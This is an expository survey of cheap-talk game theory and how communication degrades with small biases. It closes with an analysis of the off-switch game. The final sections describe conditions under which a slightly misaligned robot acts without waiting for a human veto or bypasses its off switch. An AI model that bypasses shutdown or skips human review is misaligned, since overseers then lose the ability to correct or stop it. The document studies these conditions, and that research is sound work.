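Each cell is twice as long as the one below it. With three cells, the lengths are 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7 of the range. Adding more cells mostly subdivides the bottom of the range, and the lengths from the top down approach 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The top cell always covers at least half the range (or at least 1 − κ, for other values of κ below 1). Even with infinitely many cells, the owner's average error is 1/12 of the range, or 8.3 kilograms out of 100, compared with 25 kilograms without communication.

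These equilibria do no harm at zero bias, because full revelation is also an equilibrium. With a constant upward bias b, which makes the gardener also want slightly more than the owner, the boundary condition becomes ℓ′ = 2ℓ + 6b and only partition equilibria remain. Each cell is more than twice as long as the one below it, so the top cell covers more than half the range however small b is. The table compares the equilibria with the most cells in this model and in the uniform–quadratic model.

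| Bias b | Cells, quadratic losses | Top cell | Cells, V-shaped losses | Top cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.263 | 4 | 0.601 |
| 0.001 | 22 | 0.087 | 7 | 0.519 |
| 0.000001 | 707 | 0.003 | 17 | 0.500 |

As the bias b goes to zero, the receiver's best equilibrium payoff does not approach its value at zero bias. Her average error tends to 1/12 of the range, but at b = 0 it is zero. Lower hemicontinuity also fails, because no equilibrium of a slightly biased game is close to the fully revealing equilibrium.

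The breakdown depends, though, on whether the bias reinforces the gardener's aversion to shortages or counteracts it. If the gardener minds shortages more but wants slightly less compost than the owner, the two tendencies offset each other. Dilmé notes that precise communication is possible for suitable biases in this direction. When κ = ½, a downward bias of 1/(6N) allows N cells of equal length, so a gardener with a bias of 1/600 in that direction can name one of a hundred equal cells.

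A little noise in the gardener's measurement can limit communication just as an upward bias does. Suppose the measurement may be wrong by up to one kilogram in either direction, with all errors equally likely. The owner wants to buy the measured amount, while the gardener wants to buy a third of a kilogram more to guard against a shortage. The noise therefore creates a small upward bias, although the two still agree on the best purchase in every true state. Dilmé proves that as the noise shrinks, every equilibrium comes close to one of the partition equilibria described above, with a top cell of about half the range or more.

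Noise does not restore the conditions of the convergence theorems, which require the payoffs to remain twice differentiable in the limit. It smooths the expected losses, but it rounds off the V only within about one kilogram of its tip, and most cells are far longer than that. The tip also sharpens as the noise decreases, so this requirement fails. A difference in how the players weigh errors then persists however small the errors become, so each short cell's length is a fixed multiple of the last instead of exceeding it by a small amount.

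A kink does not prevent precise communication if both players weigh errors alike. The published version of Dilmé's paper, *Communication between unbiased agents* (2023), considers players who agree on the best action. It states that communication converges to full information as the number of messages grows if and only if the two players have the same local relative preference for avoiding small upward and downward mistakes.

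Such differences can arise in ordinary settings, as in Dilmé's example of two managers who share a firm's profits equally. One estimates demand, and the other decides how much to produce and bears a personal cost for the effort. Suppose each unit sells for 1, its materials cost 1/3 and the effort costs the second manager 1/12. Both managers want production to equal demand. A lost sale costs the estimating manager 1/3 and an unsold unit costs that manager 1/6, while each costs the producing manager 1/4. This is again the case κ = ½, and even a slight error in the demand estimate leaves the top half of the range under a single message.

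For the question of what happens near a common payoff, the example has an important limitation. The gardener and the owner agree on the best action, but they don't have the same payoff even when b = 0. Spector's theorem assumes that the whole payoff functions converge. If the gardener's weights also approach the owner's, so that κ goes to 1, the damage disappears. In the limit of vanishing upward bias, the owner's average error in the best equilibrium is

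(1 − κ) / (4(1 + κ)),

which is 1.3% of the range at κ = 0.9 and 0.13% at κ = 0.99. Her payoff is therefore discontinuous in the bias when κ is fixed at ½, yet a sender whose payoff is close to hers in every respect can still inform her well. Dilmé suggests that the distance between ideal actions may simply be an inadequate measure of misalignment. A sender can want the right action in every state and still be unable to report it precisely, because of how the sender weighs mistakes.

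### Uncertainty about what the other player believes

The results so far assume that the bias is common knowledge, meaning that both players know it, both know that the other knows it, and so on. Miura and Yamashita (2018), in *Divergent Interpretation and Divergent Prediction in Communication*, weaken this assumption slightly by making it common knowledge only that the bias lies between −ε and ε. The losses in their model are quadratic, so the results below do not depend on kinks.

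Suppose ε is one kilogram and the beds need 50. If each side believes the bias is zero, and that the other believes this too, the gardener says "50" and the owner buys 50. If the gardener instead has a bias of one kilogram and thinks the owner trusts every report, the gardener says "51". An owner who expects this subtracts one from whatever she hears. A gardener who expects the subtraction says "52", and an owner who expects "52" subtracts two.

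Each further round can add a kilogram to the exaggeration and a kilogram to the discount, although nobody doubts that the true bias is at most one kilogram. After 30 rounds, one possible owner subtracts 30 from every report. If her gardener is the kind she expects, the exaggeration and the discount cancel, and she buys 50. But if she meets the honest gardener, who says "50", she buys 20. If the gardener who expects a discount of 29 says "80" to an owner who takes reports at face value, she buys 80.

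Miura and Yamashita call the two halves of this spiral divergent interpretation, where different possible receivers draw different conclusions from the same message, and divergent prediction, where different possible senders expect different reactions to it. The two reinforce each other because discounting gives the sender a reason to exaggerate, which in turn gives the receiver a reason to discount.

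Their main theorem considers equilibria in which communication is exact whenever both players commonly believe that the bias is zero. For every ε above zero, they construct a set of possible beliefs under which such an equilibrium exists and every such equilibrium allows any action to follow any state. If ε is a tenth of a kilogram instead of one kilogram, the spiral takes ten times as many rounds to produce the same error.

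The theorem establishes which actions are possible, but not how likely they are. In the construction, each player is certain of the other's type, and in the pairs where communication fails, at least one player is mistaken. These beliefs don't come from a common prior, a single probability distribution that both players start with and update on their own information. Without one, it is hard to say how much the receiver should expect to lose. The model allows for an owner who is certain that her gardener is 30 rounds deep in the spiral, but it gives no reason to think such owners are common.

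Miura and Yamashita also give a weaker version with a common prior. In their example with ε = 0.1, the sender is biased in about 90% of cases, and the receiver knows by exactly how much. In 10% of cases the sender has no bias, and the receiver is 99% sure of that. In one case in a thousand, a biased sender faces a receiver who takes the report at face value.

Because of that rare case, every biased sender adds 900 times their own bias to every report. A receiver who knows the bias subtracts the same amount and chooses the right action. The sender would prefer a slightly higher action, but exaggerating further would increase the error with a trusting receiver, and these two effects balance at 900 times the bias. A trusting receiver's action can be wrong by as much as 90, although the bias is never more than 0.1.

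The receiver's expected squared error in this equilibrium is (1 − ε)²/(3ε), which grows without limit as ε shrinks. It is 2.7 at ε = 0.1 and about 33 at ε = 0.01. But at ε = 0.01 the harmful pairing has a probability of one in a million, and the loss comes from errors of up to 9,900. Errors this large are possible only because the state and action can be any number. If both were restricted to the range from 0 to 1, no error could exceed 1, so the harmful pairing could add at most a millionth to the expected squared error.

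The common-prior version is also limited because it treats all real numbers as equally likely states, which no probability distribution can do. The beliefs in the example change with ε, and Miura and Yamashita construct one bad equilibrium without showing that every equilibrium with nearly exact communication is bad. They describe the result as suggestive. Throughout the paper they consider only pure strategies, in which players never randomise. They report that a slightly weaker form of the main theorem holds when states and actions are bounded, but don't include it in the paper. The Toulouse School of Economics lists the article only as a working paper.

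Their other theorems limit the damage. If an equilibrium lacks either divergent interpretation or divergent prediction, the actions that can follow a given state stay within bounds. If the density of the state is also well behaved, the average spread between the highest and lowest of these actions becomes small as ε shrinks, leaving aside extreme states that together have a tiny probability. (A small spread is not the same as a small error. In a babbling equilibrium the receiver does the same thing every time, so the spread is zero.)

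If both players share a single prior over the state and the bias, neither half of the spiral can occur. The receiver may still be unsure of the sender's bias, but the sender knows how the receiver will interpret each message. The spiral starts when the players disagree about what each believes about the bias. Publishing even a rough estimate that both sides accept would help to prevent this.

Miura and Yamashita contrast their theorem with a 2018 result by Blume, who found that when players are unsure which messages the other can use, a small enough amount of this uncertainty has a negligible effect. Miura and Yamashita also leave open what happens if the players do not start from exact communication at zero bias. Coarser equilibria of the aligned game might be less fragile, and they suggest that behaviour in nearby games could be used to rank these equilibria.

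## Many equilibria at every bias, and arguments for choosing the informative one

The convergence results so far concern the most informative equilibrium, but players may reach a different one even when their payoffs are identical. At zero bias the uniform–quadratic model has infinitely many equilibria, including babbling. A small bias removes the finest of these but leaves babbling. How much the receiver loses from a small bias therefore depends on which equilibrium the players reach with the bias and which they reach without it.

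### The equilibria at zero bias and just above it

When b is above zero, there is exactly one equilibrium for each number of cells N, from one up to the maximum that fits. By the recursion for cell lengths, the upper boundary of the i-th cell lies at

i/N − 2b·i(N − i).

The first term divides the range equally, and the second lowers each boundary. At b = 0 the second term is zero, so the N cells are equal. This is an equilibrium for every N, because the receiver chooses the midpoint of the reported cell, and the midpoint nearest to the state is always the midpoint of the cell containing the state. Full revelation is also an equilibrium.

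There are no other equilibria at b = 0, apart from variations that don't affect payoffs, such as which word stands for which cell. To see why, group together the states that lead to the same action. The sender always picks the available action nearest to the state, so each group is an interval or a single point, and the receiver's action is the group's midpoint. Suppose one group is an interval of length ℓ that ends at x, below the top of the range. A sender just below x gets an action about ℓ/2 away. No available action can be closer to x than ℓ/2, or this sender would choose it. States just above x must therefore lead to an action ℓ/2 above x, which is the midpoint of a group that starts at x and so also has length ℓ. The same reasoning works downwards from the first interval. So if any group is an interval, the whole range is divided into intervals of equal length, and if none is, the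 sender reveals every state.

The boundary formula also implies that the equilibria at small biases converge to exactly this set. If N stays fixed while b shrinks, each boundary is at most bN²/2 from its position at b = 0, and this bound goes to zero. If N grows without limit, the longest cell shrinks to zero, because its length is 1/N + 2b(N − 1), which is below 2/N when N cells fit. So the limit of any convergent sequence of equilibria, as the bias goes to zero, is an equilibrium of the aligned game, and every equilibrium of the aligned game is such a limit. The equilibrium set, measured by the actions that follow each state, is therefore both upper and lower hemicontinuous at zero bias.

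The table gives the receiver's loss in some of these equilibria. A dash means that the equilibrium does not exist at that bias.

| Cells | b = 0.05 | b = 0.01 | b = 0.001 | b = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (babbling) | 0.0833 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |
| 2 | 0.0233 | 0.0209 | 0.0208 | 0.0208 |
| 3 | 0.0159 | 0.0095 | 0.0093 | 0.0093 |
| 7 | – | 0.0033 | 0.0017 | 0.0017 |
| 22 | – | – | 0.00033 | 0.00017 |
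| Full revelation | – | – | – | 0 |

Reducing the bias adds better equilibria without removing the worse ones. The receiver's loss from babbling is 1/12 at every bias. An owner in a babbling equilibrium with a perfectly aligned gardener loses 25 times as much as one in the best equilibrium with a gardener whose bias is 0.01.

The outcome may change abruptly even though the equilibrium set changes continuously. If aligned players revealed everything and slightly biased players babbled, each pair would be in equilibrium, and the loss would jump from 0 to 1/12.

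### Why babbling survives perfect alignment

Babbling is an equilibrium even when the players are aligned, because neither gains by changing strategy alone. Both would gain by changing together, but the definition of equilibrium only considers changes by one player at a time.

Gordon, Kartik and colleagues (2022), in *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games*, give an example with common payoffs. In gardening terms, the beds either need compost or don't, with equal probability, and the owner either buys some or doesn't. Both players get 2 if the purchase matches the need and 0 otherwise. The gardener can say "yes" or "no". In one equilibrium "yes" means that the beds need compost, in another it means that they don't, and both equilibria give each player 2. In a third, the gardener flips a coin to choose between these two codes, and the owner flips her own coin to choose how to read the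 answer. Each then gets 1 on average, and neither can do better by changing strategy alone. Gordon and colleagues note that this third equilibrium passes the standard refinements, the tests game theorists use to rule out implausible equilibria.

Many of those tests depend on what the receiver should conclude from a message that nobody was expected to send. Kartik (2003), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, explains why these tests don't help with cheap talk. The receiver can interpret an unexpected message the same way as an expected one, so no sender gains by sending it. A babbling gardener might even choose at random from every available message, so that no message is unexpected.

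Economists who apply the model usually assume the most informative equilibrium, because both players expect to do better in it. This argument is strong at zero bias, because full revelation gives the sender the ideal action in every state, so no sender would prefer another equilibrium.

With a positive bias, some senders prefer babbling. Chen, Kartik and Sobel (2008), in *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria*, note that when there are several equilibria, babbling gives the sender exactly the ideal action in one state. When the beds need 49 kilograms, a gardener who wants one kilogram extra would like the owner to buy 50, and an owner who hears only babbling does buy 50. This gardener prefers babbling to the seven-cell equilibrium whenever the beds need between about 45 and 55 kilograms. The share of such states is roughly √b, so it shrinks to zero as the bias does. Kartik's more basic objection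 is that choosing an equilibrium for its joint benefits is a cooperative idea, and applying it to players who act separately is somewhat ad hoc.

### New messages that deserve belief

People who share a language can send messages that are unused in a given equilibrium. Farrell (1993), in *Meaning and Credibility in Cheap-Talk Games*, calls such a message a neologism. The receiver understands its literal meaning but must decide whether to believe it. She should believe it if the senders who would gain from being believed are exactly those for whom the message is true. An equilibrium is neologism-proof if no neologism meets this condition.

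Suppose that an unbiased gardener and the owner are babbling, so the owner always buys 50 kilograms. The gardener announces that the beds need less than a third of the maximum. If the owner believes this, she buys 16.7 kilograms, the average of the amounts consistent with the message. The gardener prefers 16.7 to 50 exactly when the beds need less than 33.3, which is when the message is true. Babbling therefore fails the test. Every equilibrium with N equal cells also fails, because the sender can credibly claim that the state lies in the lowest third of the lowest cell. Full revelation passes, since the sender already gets the ideal action in every state.

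At zero bias, then, the test selects only full revelation, but at small positive biases it selects no equilibrium. Even the most informative equilibrium fails. At b = 0.01, that equilibrium has seven cells, and the owner buys 86.9 kilograms after the highest report. A gardener could announce that the beds need at least 89.9. An owner who believed this would buy about 95, and the gardener prefers 95 to 86.9 exactly when the announcement is true.

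Adopting the new message permanently wouldn't help, though, because it would put a cell about 10 kilograms long above one about 16 kilograms long, and with an upward bias each cell has to be longer than the one below. Chen and colleagues report that in the uniform–quadratic model no equilibrium passes Farrell's test whenever there is more than one. As a selection rule, the test is therefore discontinuous at b = 0, where it selects full revelation, whereas for small positive biases it selects no equilibrium.

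Other approaches based on a shared language don't fill this gap. Rabin (1990), in *Communication between rational agents*, combines a rich language with rational players, without requiring equilibrium play. His approach guarantees communication in some games, but Chen and colleagues note that it eliminates none of the equilibria in the uniform–quadratic model. Blume (2022), in *Meaning in Communication Games*, starts from a pre-existing language and works out step by step how a sender might reason about using it strategically. Unlike Farrell's test, this procedure always leaves at least one equilibrium. It gives sharp predictions when the players have common interests, as they do in the aligned game.

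Some evidence suggests that people respond to the incentives Farrell describes. Lai and Lim (2018), in *Meaning and credibility in experimental cheap‐talk games*, had people play sender and receiver in the laboratory. The players used a fully revealing equilibrium more often when it was neologism-proof. When senders departed from an equilibrium, the credibility of the new message predicted how they did so.

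### When the lowest sender would rather be identified

Chen and colleagues propose a weaker test, which they call "no incentive to separate", or NITS. It applies only to the sender in the lowest state, who must like the equilibrium outcome at least as much as the action the receiver would take if she knew the state.

This condition can fail even with an upward bias. The sender usually wants the receiver to think the state is higher than it is, so being taken for the lowest type should rarely be attractive. But when the lowest state shares a message with many much higher ones, the receiver's response can be too high even for a sender who likes high actions.

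In the uniform–quadratic model the test is easy to work out. At θ = 0 the sender's ideal action is b. If the receiver knew the state she would choose 0, which is b too low. In equilibrium she chooses the midpoint of the lowest cell, ℓ₁/2. The sender likes this at least as much if it is no more than b above the ideal, so NITS requires

ℓ₁ ≤ 4b.

An equilibrium with one more cell exists exactly when the lowest cell is longer than 4b. Every equilibrium except the one with the most cells therefore fails the test.

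For example, at b = 0.01 the lowest cell of the six-cell equilibrium is 6.7 kilograms long. When the beds need nothing, the owner buys 3.3 kilograms, but the gardener wants 1 kilogram and would rather get none than 3.3. In the seven-cell equilibrium the owner buys 1.1 kilograms, which is almost ideal for the gardener.

At b = 0 the condition becomes ℓ₁ ≤ 0, which only full revelation satisfies. The outcome NITS selects is therefore continuous at zero bias.

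Chen and colleagues define the test only for a sender who wants a higher action than the receiver in every state. At zero bias, the lowest state has no special role. Hertel and Smith (2011), in *Not so cheap talk*, apply NITS to this case in a model with discrete messages, each costlier than the one before. They find that an equilibrium with n actions has n + 1 states in which the sender has the most to gain by deviating, and that testing any one of these states gives the same result.

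In one of their examples, the first message is free and each later one costs 0.01 more than the last. Equilibria with one, two, three and four messages all exist at zero bias, but only those with four messages pass NITS. Their cells have lengths 0.363, 0.302, 0.227 and 0.108, and the most costly message covers the shortest cell. When messages are costly and the bias is positive, though, several equilibria can pass. With the same costs and a bias of 0.245, a two-message equilibrium passes, and so does one in which the sender uses the free message in every state.

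NITS also works in some games where the informed player holds a veto, as the human does in the original off-switch game. Chen and colleagues apply it to a model by Matthews in which an informed player sends a message, the other player makes a proposal, and the informed player accepts or rejects it. With quadratic losses and a uniform distribution, the uninformative equilibrium satisfies NITS only if no informative equilibrium exists.

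### Where the test comes from

In the original game, the lowest sender cannot prove the state or be sure of being identified, so NITS needs justification. Most arguments for it involve changing the game slightly and checking which equilibria remain as the change becomes small.

Chen and colleagues consider a sender who can prove that the state is no higher than it really is. An upward-biased sender might seem to have no use for this. But the sender in the lowest state can now prove exactly what the state is, and will do so in any equilibrium that fails NITS. Equilibria that pass remain, and no new ones appear. (Letting the sender prove that the state is no lower than it really is has a much greater effect. The sender in the highest state would do so, then the sender in the next highest, and so on down until every state was revealed.)

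They also add a small chance that the sender always tells the truth and a small chance that the receiver believes everything. In a separate version, lying slightly lowers the sender's payoff. In both cases, they study equilibria in which a sender in a higher state never sends a lower message. These equilibria converge to ones that pass NITS as the added chances, or the penalty for lying, shrink to zero. Without that restriction, the argument from honest senders and credulous receivers fails, and in a version with finitely many states, messages and actions, any equilibrium of the original game can be the limit.

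Kartik's earlier paper shows how a tiny lying cost can rule out babbling. The sender makes a formal report, which costs more the further it is from the truth, and adds an informal message that costs nothing. When the lying cost is small enough, there are equilibria in which every sender makes the highest possible formal report and only the informal message conveys information. Lower reports are then unused, and under Kartik's refinement the receiver attributes an unusually low one to the sender in the lowest state. That sender can therefore reveal the state at almost no cost, so babbling can't survive if any informative cheap-talk equilibrium exists.

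*On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (Kartik, 2005) replaces lying costs with money the sender can publicly destroy. A sender with enough money can reveal the state exactly at any bias by burning more in higher states. In the uniform–quadratic model, the sender burns 2bθ at state θ, which averages b. Coarse reports lower the sender's payoff by only about b/3, so the sender burns roughly three times as much as exact revelation saves.

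Kartik proves that as a cap on how much the sender can burn falls to zero, the equilibrium set converges to that of ordinary cheap talk. Babbling remains an equilibrium, since the sender can burn nothing. D1, a common refinement, eliminates no cheap-talk equilibrium when the cap is small. Kartik also requires that senders in higher states burn at least as much as those in lower ones, and that the receiver infer a state at least as high when she sees more money burned. Under Crawford and Sobel's regularity condition, which the uniform–quadratic model meets, only the most informative equilibrium then remains as the cap falls to zero. He warns that this refinement is quite strong. Burning money costs the same in every state, so there is no obvious reason for senders in higher states to burn more.

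These arguments all give the lowest sender an easy way to be identified, so they all lead back to the condition ℓ₁ ≤ 4b. They also rely on messages or costs having an order that both players recognise.

### Ruling out bad strategies one at a time

Gordon and colleagues assume such an order from the start. Their players use monotonic strategies: the sender never sends a lower message in a higher state, and the receiver never responds to a higher message with a lower action. The order also governs how the receiver interprets messages that are rarely sent. Gordon and colleagues then ask which strategies remain after repeatedly deleting weakly dominated ones. A strategy is weakly dominated if some other strategy never does worse and sometimes does better.

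In their main example, b is 0.05 and the three messages are low, middle and high. Whatever the sender's strategy, the high message comes from all the states above some cutoff. The average of those states is at least 0.5, so the receiver has no reason to respond with anything lower. Likewise, she has no reason to respond to the low message with anything above 0.5.

The sender can work this out, so a sender whose state is below 0.2, who wants an action below 0.25, will never send the high message, which brings at least 0.5, and a sender whose state is above 0.7 will never send the low one. Knowing this, the receiver responds to the high message with at least 0.6, the average of the states from 0.2 to 1, and to the low message with at most 0.35. This rules out babbling, because the two messages must lead to different actions. Further rounds narrow the ranges until only the three-cell equilibrium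 is left.

If there are more than three messages, the sender ends up using only the three highest. Gordon and colleagues prove that the same happens whenever a single equilibrium passes NITS and there are enough messages for it. (They prove this for one particular order of deletion, and for every order under a modified definition of dominance.)

They obtain the same result from a process in which each player repeatedly best-responds to what the other did last. The table shows this process starting from babbling at b = 0.05, using their updating rules. In each round, the sender chooses new boundaries between the three messages, and then the receiver adjusts her actions.

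| Round | Lower boundary | Upper boundary | Receiver loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start (babbling) | – | – | 0.0833 |
| 1 | 0.450 | 0.450 | 0.0215 |
| 2 | 0.288 | 0.538 | 0.0115 |
| 3 | 0.228 | 0.541 | 0.0116 |
| 4 | 0.199 | 0.527 | 0.0124 |
| Limit | 0.133 | 0.467 | 0.0159 |

The receiver does best early on, before the sender has fully adjusted to how she reads each message. After that, the sender exaggerates more and more at the boundaries, and the receiver loses some of her gain.

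The theorem assumes an upward bias, but the same updating rules can be run at b = 0. Each boundary then moves to a weighted average of its own position and those of its two neighbours, which gradually evens out the cells. With M messages, the process ends with M equal cells. For small positive b it ends close to this partition, so its outcome is continuous at zero bias too. A small bias makes little difference when the vocabulary is small. With three messages, the receiver's loss is 0.0093 at zero bias and 0.0095 at b = 0.01.

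This argument depends largely on restricting players to monotonic strategies. In the example with two states, two messages and common payoffs, weak dominance alone eliminates nothing, because "yes" could still mean no. Once the players can use only the conventional order, honest answers weakly dominate everything else, and only the informative equilibrium remains. The order must also be common knowledge, which is a reasonable assumption for two people who speak the same language, but much less so for players who have to invent a code.

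Without the regularity condition, more than one equilibrium may pass NITS, and where the process ends can then depend on where it starts. If the direction of the bias changes with the state, so that the sender wants higher actions in low states and lower actions in high states, it isn't clear which state the test should examine.

Gordon and colleagues also describe an argument by Dilmé that doesn't begin by restricting strategies. Dilmé calls an equilibrium robust if every game with slightly different payoffs has an equilibrium close to it. With an upward bias and the usual regularity condition, only the most informative equilibrium is robust.

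### A discontinuity that comes from reporting costs

The way a cost vanishes can matter as much as the fact that it vanishes. Bertomeu (2026), in *Private Languages*, studies a sender who has a private reference point, such as the output of an internal valuation model, and pays a cost for reporting something different from it. The receiver cannot see the reference point. With no reporting cost, this is ordinary cheap talk. But as a positive cost becomes very small, Bertomeu finds equilibria in which the receiver learns the state almost exactly, even though the bias stays the same. (The result assumes that suitable equilibria exist and stay well behaved as the cost falls.)

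It works because a sender exaggerates a great deal when exaggeration costs little. As the cost falls, reports spread over a wider scale, and differences between states become large relative to the noise in the reference point. The cost per unit of exaggeration goes to zero, but the sender's total cost does not. For a uniform state and quadratic losses, Bertomeu's formula gives an expected reporting cost of b in the limit, which is what a sender would burn on average to reveal every state in Kartik's model. When Kartik's cap falls to zero, total spending must also fall to zero, which is why his model returns to cheap talk and Bertomeu's does not.

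The jump in Bertomeu's model occurs when the reporting cost reaches zero at a fixed bias b. In the uniform–quadratic model, the receiver's loss goes from nearly 0 at a tiny reporting cost to about b/3 or more at zero cost, so the jump shrinks with the bias. When the reporting cost stays at zero and the bias shrinks, Bertomeu finds no discontinuity in the best cheap-talk equilibrium, and both players' payoffs approach their full-information values. He shows that both players prefer this equilibrium to costly reports when the bias is small enough, even if a cheap-talk label accompanies those reports.

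## Deference to a human who knows her own preferences when the robot is slightly misaligned

In the original off-switch game, the human knows U and moves last, so she vetoes the action exactly when U is negative, whatever the robot wants. The players therefore don't have to settle on one of many equilibria, and we can work out what the robot does when it gets a small bonus β for acting. If the robot thinks U might be negative, it still waits for her decision when β is below a threshold, so she loses nothing.

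### How large the bonus can be

A robot with an action bonus gets U + β if the action goes ahead and 0 if it doesn't. When U is positive, waiting and acting at once have the same result, because the human allows the action. When U is negative, waiting gives the robot 0 and acting gives it U + β. So the robot prefers to wait if U + β is negative on average over the cases she would veto, which means

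β < E[−U | U < 0].

The right-hand side is the average harm that a veto prevents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do not derive this threshold, since their robot has no bonus, but it follows directly from their model. The robot also has no reason to switch itself off, because waiting gives it U + β if the human allows the action and 0 if she vetoes it.

For the earlier action, worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2, the threshold is 20, twice what the action is worth when it goes well. With a bonus of 5, the robot's expected payoff is 0.8 × 15 = 12 from waiting and 12 − 0.2 × 15 = 9 from acting.

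The misalignment can vary with the state. Suppose the robot gets U + m, where m never exceeds β. Over the cases she would veto, the average of U + m is at most the average of U + β, so the same bound keeps the robot from acting at once. Only those cases matter for this choice, so m could be enormous where she would allow the action. If m can also be negative, the robot might prefer to switch itself off, but it won't if m never falls below −β and β is also less than E[U | U > 0].

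If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the threshold is

σ · φ(μ/σ) / Φ(−μ/σ) − μ,

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ is the probability of falling below a given value. The table gives some examples. The last column is the expected harm that her veto would have blocked, which she suffers if the robot acts at once.

| Mean of U | Standard deviation | Chance of a veto | Threshold for β | Human's loss above it |
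|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 84% | 1.29 | 1.08 |
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1 | 16% | 0.53 | 0.083 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.19 | 0.0042 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.003% | 0.056 | 0.0000018 |

As the robot becomes certain that the action is good, the threshold shrinks to zero, roughly like σ²/μ. If an already confident robot's uncertainty halves, the largest bonus it can have while still deferring therefore falls to about a quarter of its previous size.

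### A step instead of a gradual loss

For a given belief, the human's payoff does not change at all until β reaches the threshold, and then it drops by the whole value of the veto. In the uniform–quadratic model of cheap talk, any positive bias costs the receiver something, about b/3 even in her best equilibrium. (The bias b is a distance and β is a payoff, but they are comparable, since a bias of b makes the two players' payoffs differ by at most about 2b.)

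The results differ for two reasons. A human who knows U has no message to interpret, so the robot's bias doesn't change how she responds. The robot also has only a few options, and each alternative to waiting leaves it worse off by a definite amount, whereas a biased sender who can report any number can always gain from a small enough lie.

The drop in the human's payoff at the threshold is also limited. It equals the threshold multiplied by the chance of a veto. The robot stops waiting only when β exceeds the threshold, so she never loses more than β times the chance of a veto. In the bottom row of the table, a bonus of 0.06 is enough to make the robot act, but she loses almost nothing because she would almost never have used the veto. This bound assumes that the robot's probabilities are right.

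### Strict incentives and indifference

The same reasoning applies to any game with a common payoff. Suppose the players are in equilibrium, and then one player's payoffs change by up to δ in each outcome. That player's equilibrium strategy may now be worth up to δ less and a deviation up to δ more, so a deviation that gained nothing before can now gain at most 2δ. The equilibrium survives if every deviation previously lowered that player's payoff by more than 2δ, but if some deviation left the payoff unchanged, an arbitrarily small change can make it profitable.

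This general bound is stricter than the threshold for β because it allows for any kind of disagreement, including a penalty in the robot's payoff for waiting itself. For a belief with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.25, waiting beats acting by only 0.0000018. The robot still waits if it gets a bonus of 0.05 when the action goes ahead, but not if it gets a penalty of 0.000002 for the delay. With a standard deviation of 1 and a bonus of 0.1, the robot waits unless it expects the action to be worth more than about 9.8. Adding a penalty of 0.001 for waiting lowers that limit to about 2.6. Garber and colleagues credit Freedman and Gleave with showing, in 2022, that the main results on the off-switch game require human feedback to carry no penalty.

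In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) gives an example in which deference depends on the robot's indifference to being shut down. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the broader framework in which a robot learns and serves a human's preferences.) Carey examines Stuart Armstrong's proposal to give the robot the same payoff for shutting down as it would have received by continuing, so that it neither seeks nor avoids the off switch. In one version of Carey's game, bypassing the switch reduces the robot's payoff by a trivial amount, so the robot lets the human switch it off. In another version, bypassing the switch increases the robot's payoff by a trivial amount, perhaps because the robot can use the switch's hardware for something else. The robot then avoids the switch, and no strategy gives the human a positive expected payoff.

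In the uniform–quadratic model with bias b, a sender can gain at most b² by lying to a receiver who believes the report, which is 0.0001 when b is 0.01. Whether a gain that small changes behaviour is partly an empirical question. If the sender ignores it, reports stay exact and the receiver loses nothing. If the sender pursues it, the receiver loses about 0.0033 even in her best equilibrium.

Some disagreements do no harm, however large they are. *The Oversight Game* (2025) studies an AI that chooses between acting and asking while a human chooses how closely to oversee it. Its guarantee assumes that each player's payoff is a shared part plus a private part that the player's own behaviour cannot influence, so the AI can gain only by raising the shared part. An action bonus violates this assumption, because the robot can collect it more often by bypassing a human who would have said no.

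### When the human makes mistakes

Most published challenges to the off-switch result keep the robot's payoff equal to the human's and drop the assumption that she always chooses correctly. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, show that the robot's choice then depends on five quantities. They are the chance that the action is good, the average benefit if it is good, the average harm if it is bad, and the chance that the human decides correctly in each case. The robot prefers waiting to acting when the harm she rightly blocks exceeds the benefit she wrongly blocks. (One term in the main theorem differs from its proof, and this condition follows the proof.)

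The threshold for β extends to a human who sometimes makes mistakes. The robot waits instead of acting if β is less than the average of −U over all the actions she vetoes, including those she vetoes by mistake. In the example with +10 and −20, a human who is wrong 10% of the time lowers the threshold from 20 to about 10.8. If she is wrong more than a third of the time, even a robot with no bonus acts without her.

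Wängberg and colleagues represent a mistaken human as someone who picks the worse option on purpose. Benavoli and colleagues find this counterintuitive. They model her mistakes as random errors in judging how good each option is, so she rarely gets an important decision wrong. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also assume that mistakes are rarer when more is at stake. For normal beliefs, they show that the advantage of waiting is

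σ² × (average rate at which her chance of allowing the action rises with U) − |μ| × (chance that she overrides the robot's best guess).

The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and the human's decisions track U closely. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if her overrides were random. Suppose μ and σ are both 1, and she judges U with a normally distributed error. If the error's standard deviation is 0.5, the threshold for β falls from 0.53 to 0.29. If it is 1, the robot acts at once even with no bonus.

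*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows that when a robot is already confident, even a small chance of error in the human's answer can make it better for the robot to act without asking. An assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with all values equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5 if Alice's answer is always right. If there is a chance ε that her answer is the reverse of her true preference, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε. Once ε is above about 1.2%, Rob does better by booking without asking.

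A bonus makes Rob even less tolerant of error. If the answers are always correct, he keeps asking as long as his bonus is below 5. If 1% of them are wrong, the limit falls to about 0.83.

The 1.2% figure depends on Alice being as likely to reject a hotel she would love as one she would slightly enjoy. Nearly all of Rob's expected loss comes from those mistaken rejections. Suppose instead that she misjudges the hotel's value by up to 10 in either direction, with all errors equally likely. She is then wrong 5% of the time, but only in close cases, and asking is still worth 40.33. Neth's other sources of error are harder to dismiss this way, because a noisy channel can turn a clear "yes" into a "no" and people sometimes lie about strong preferences too.

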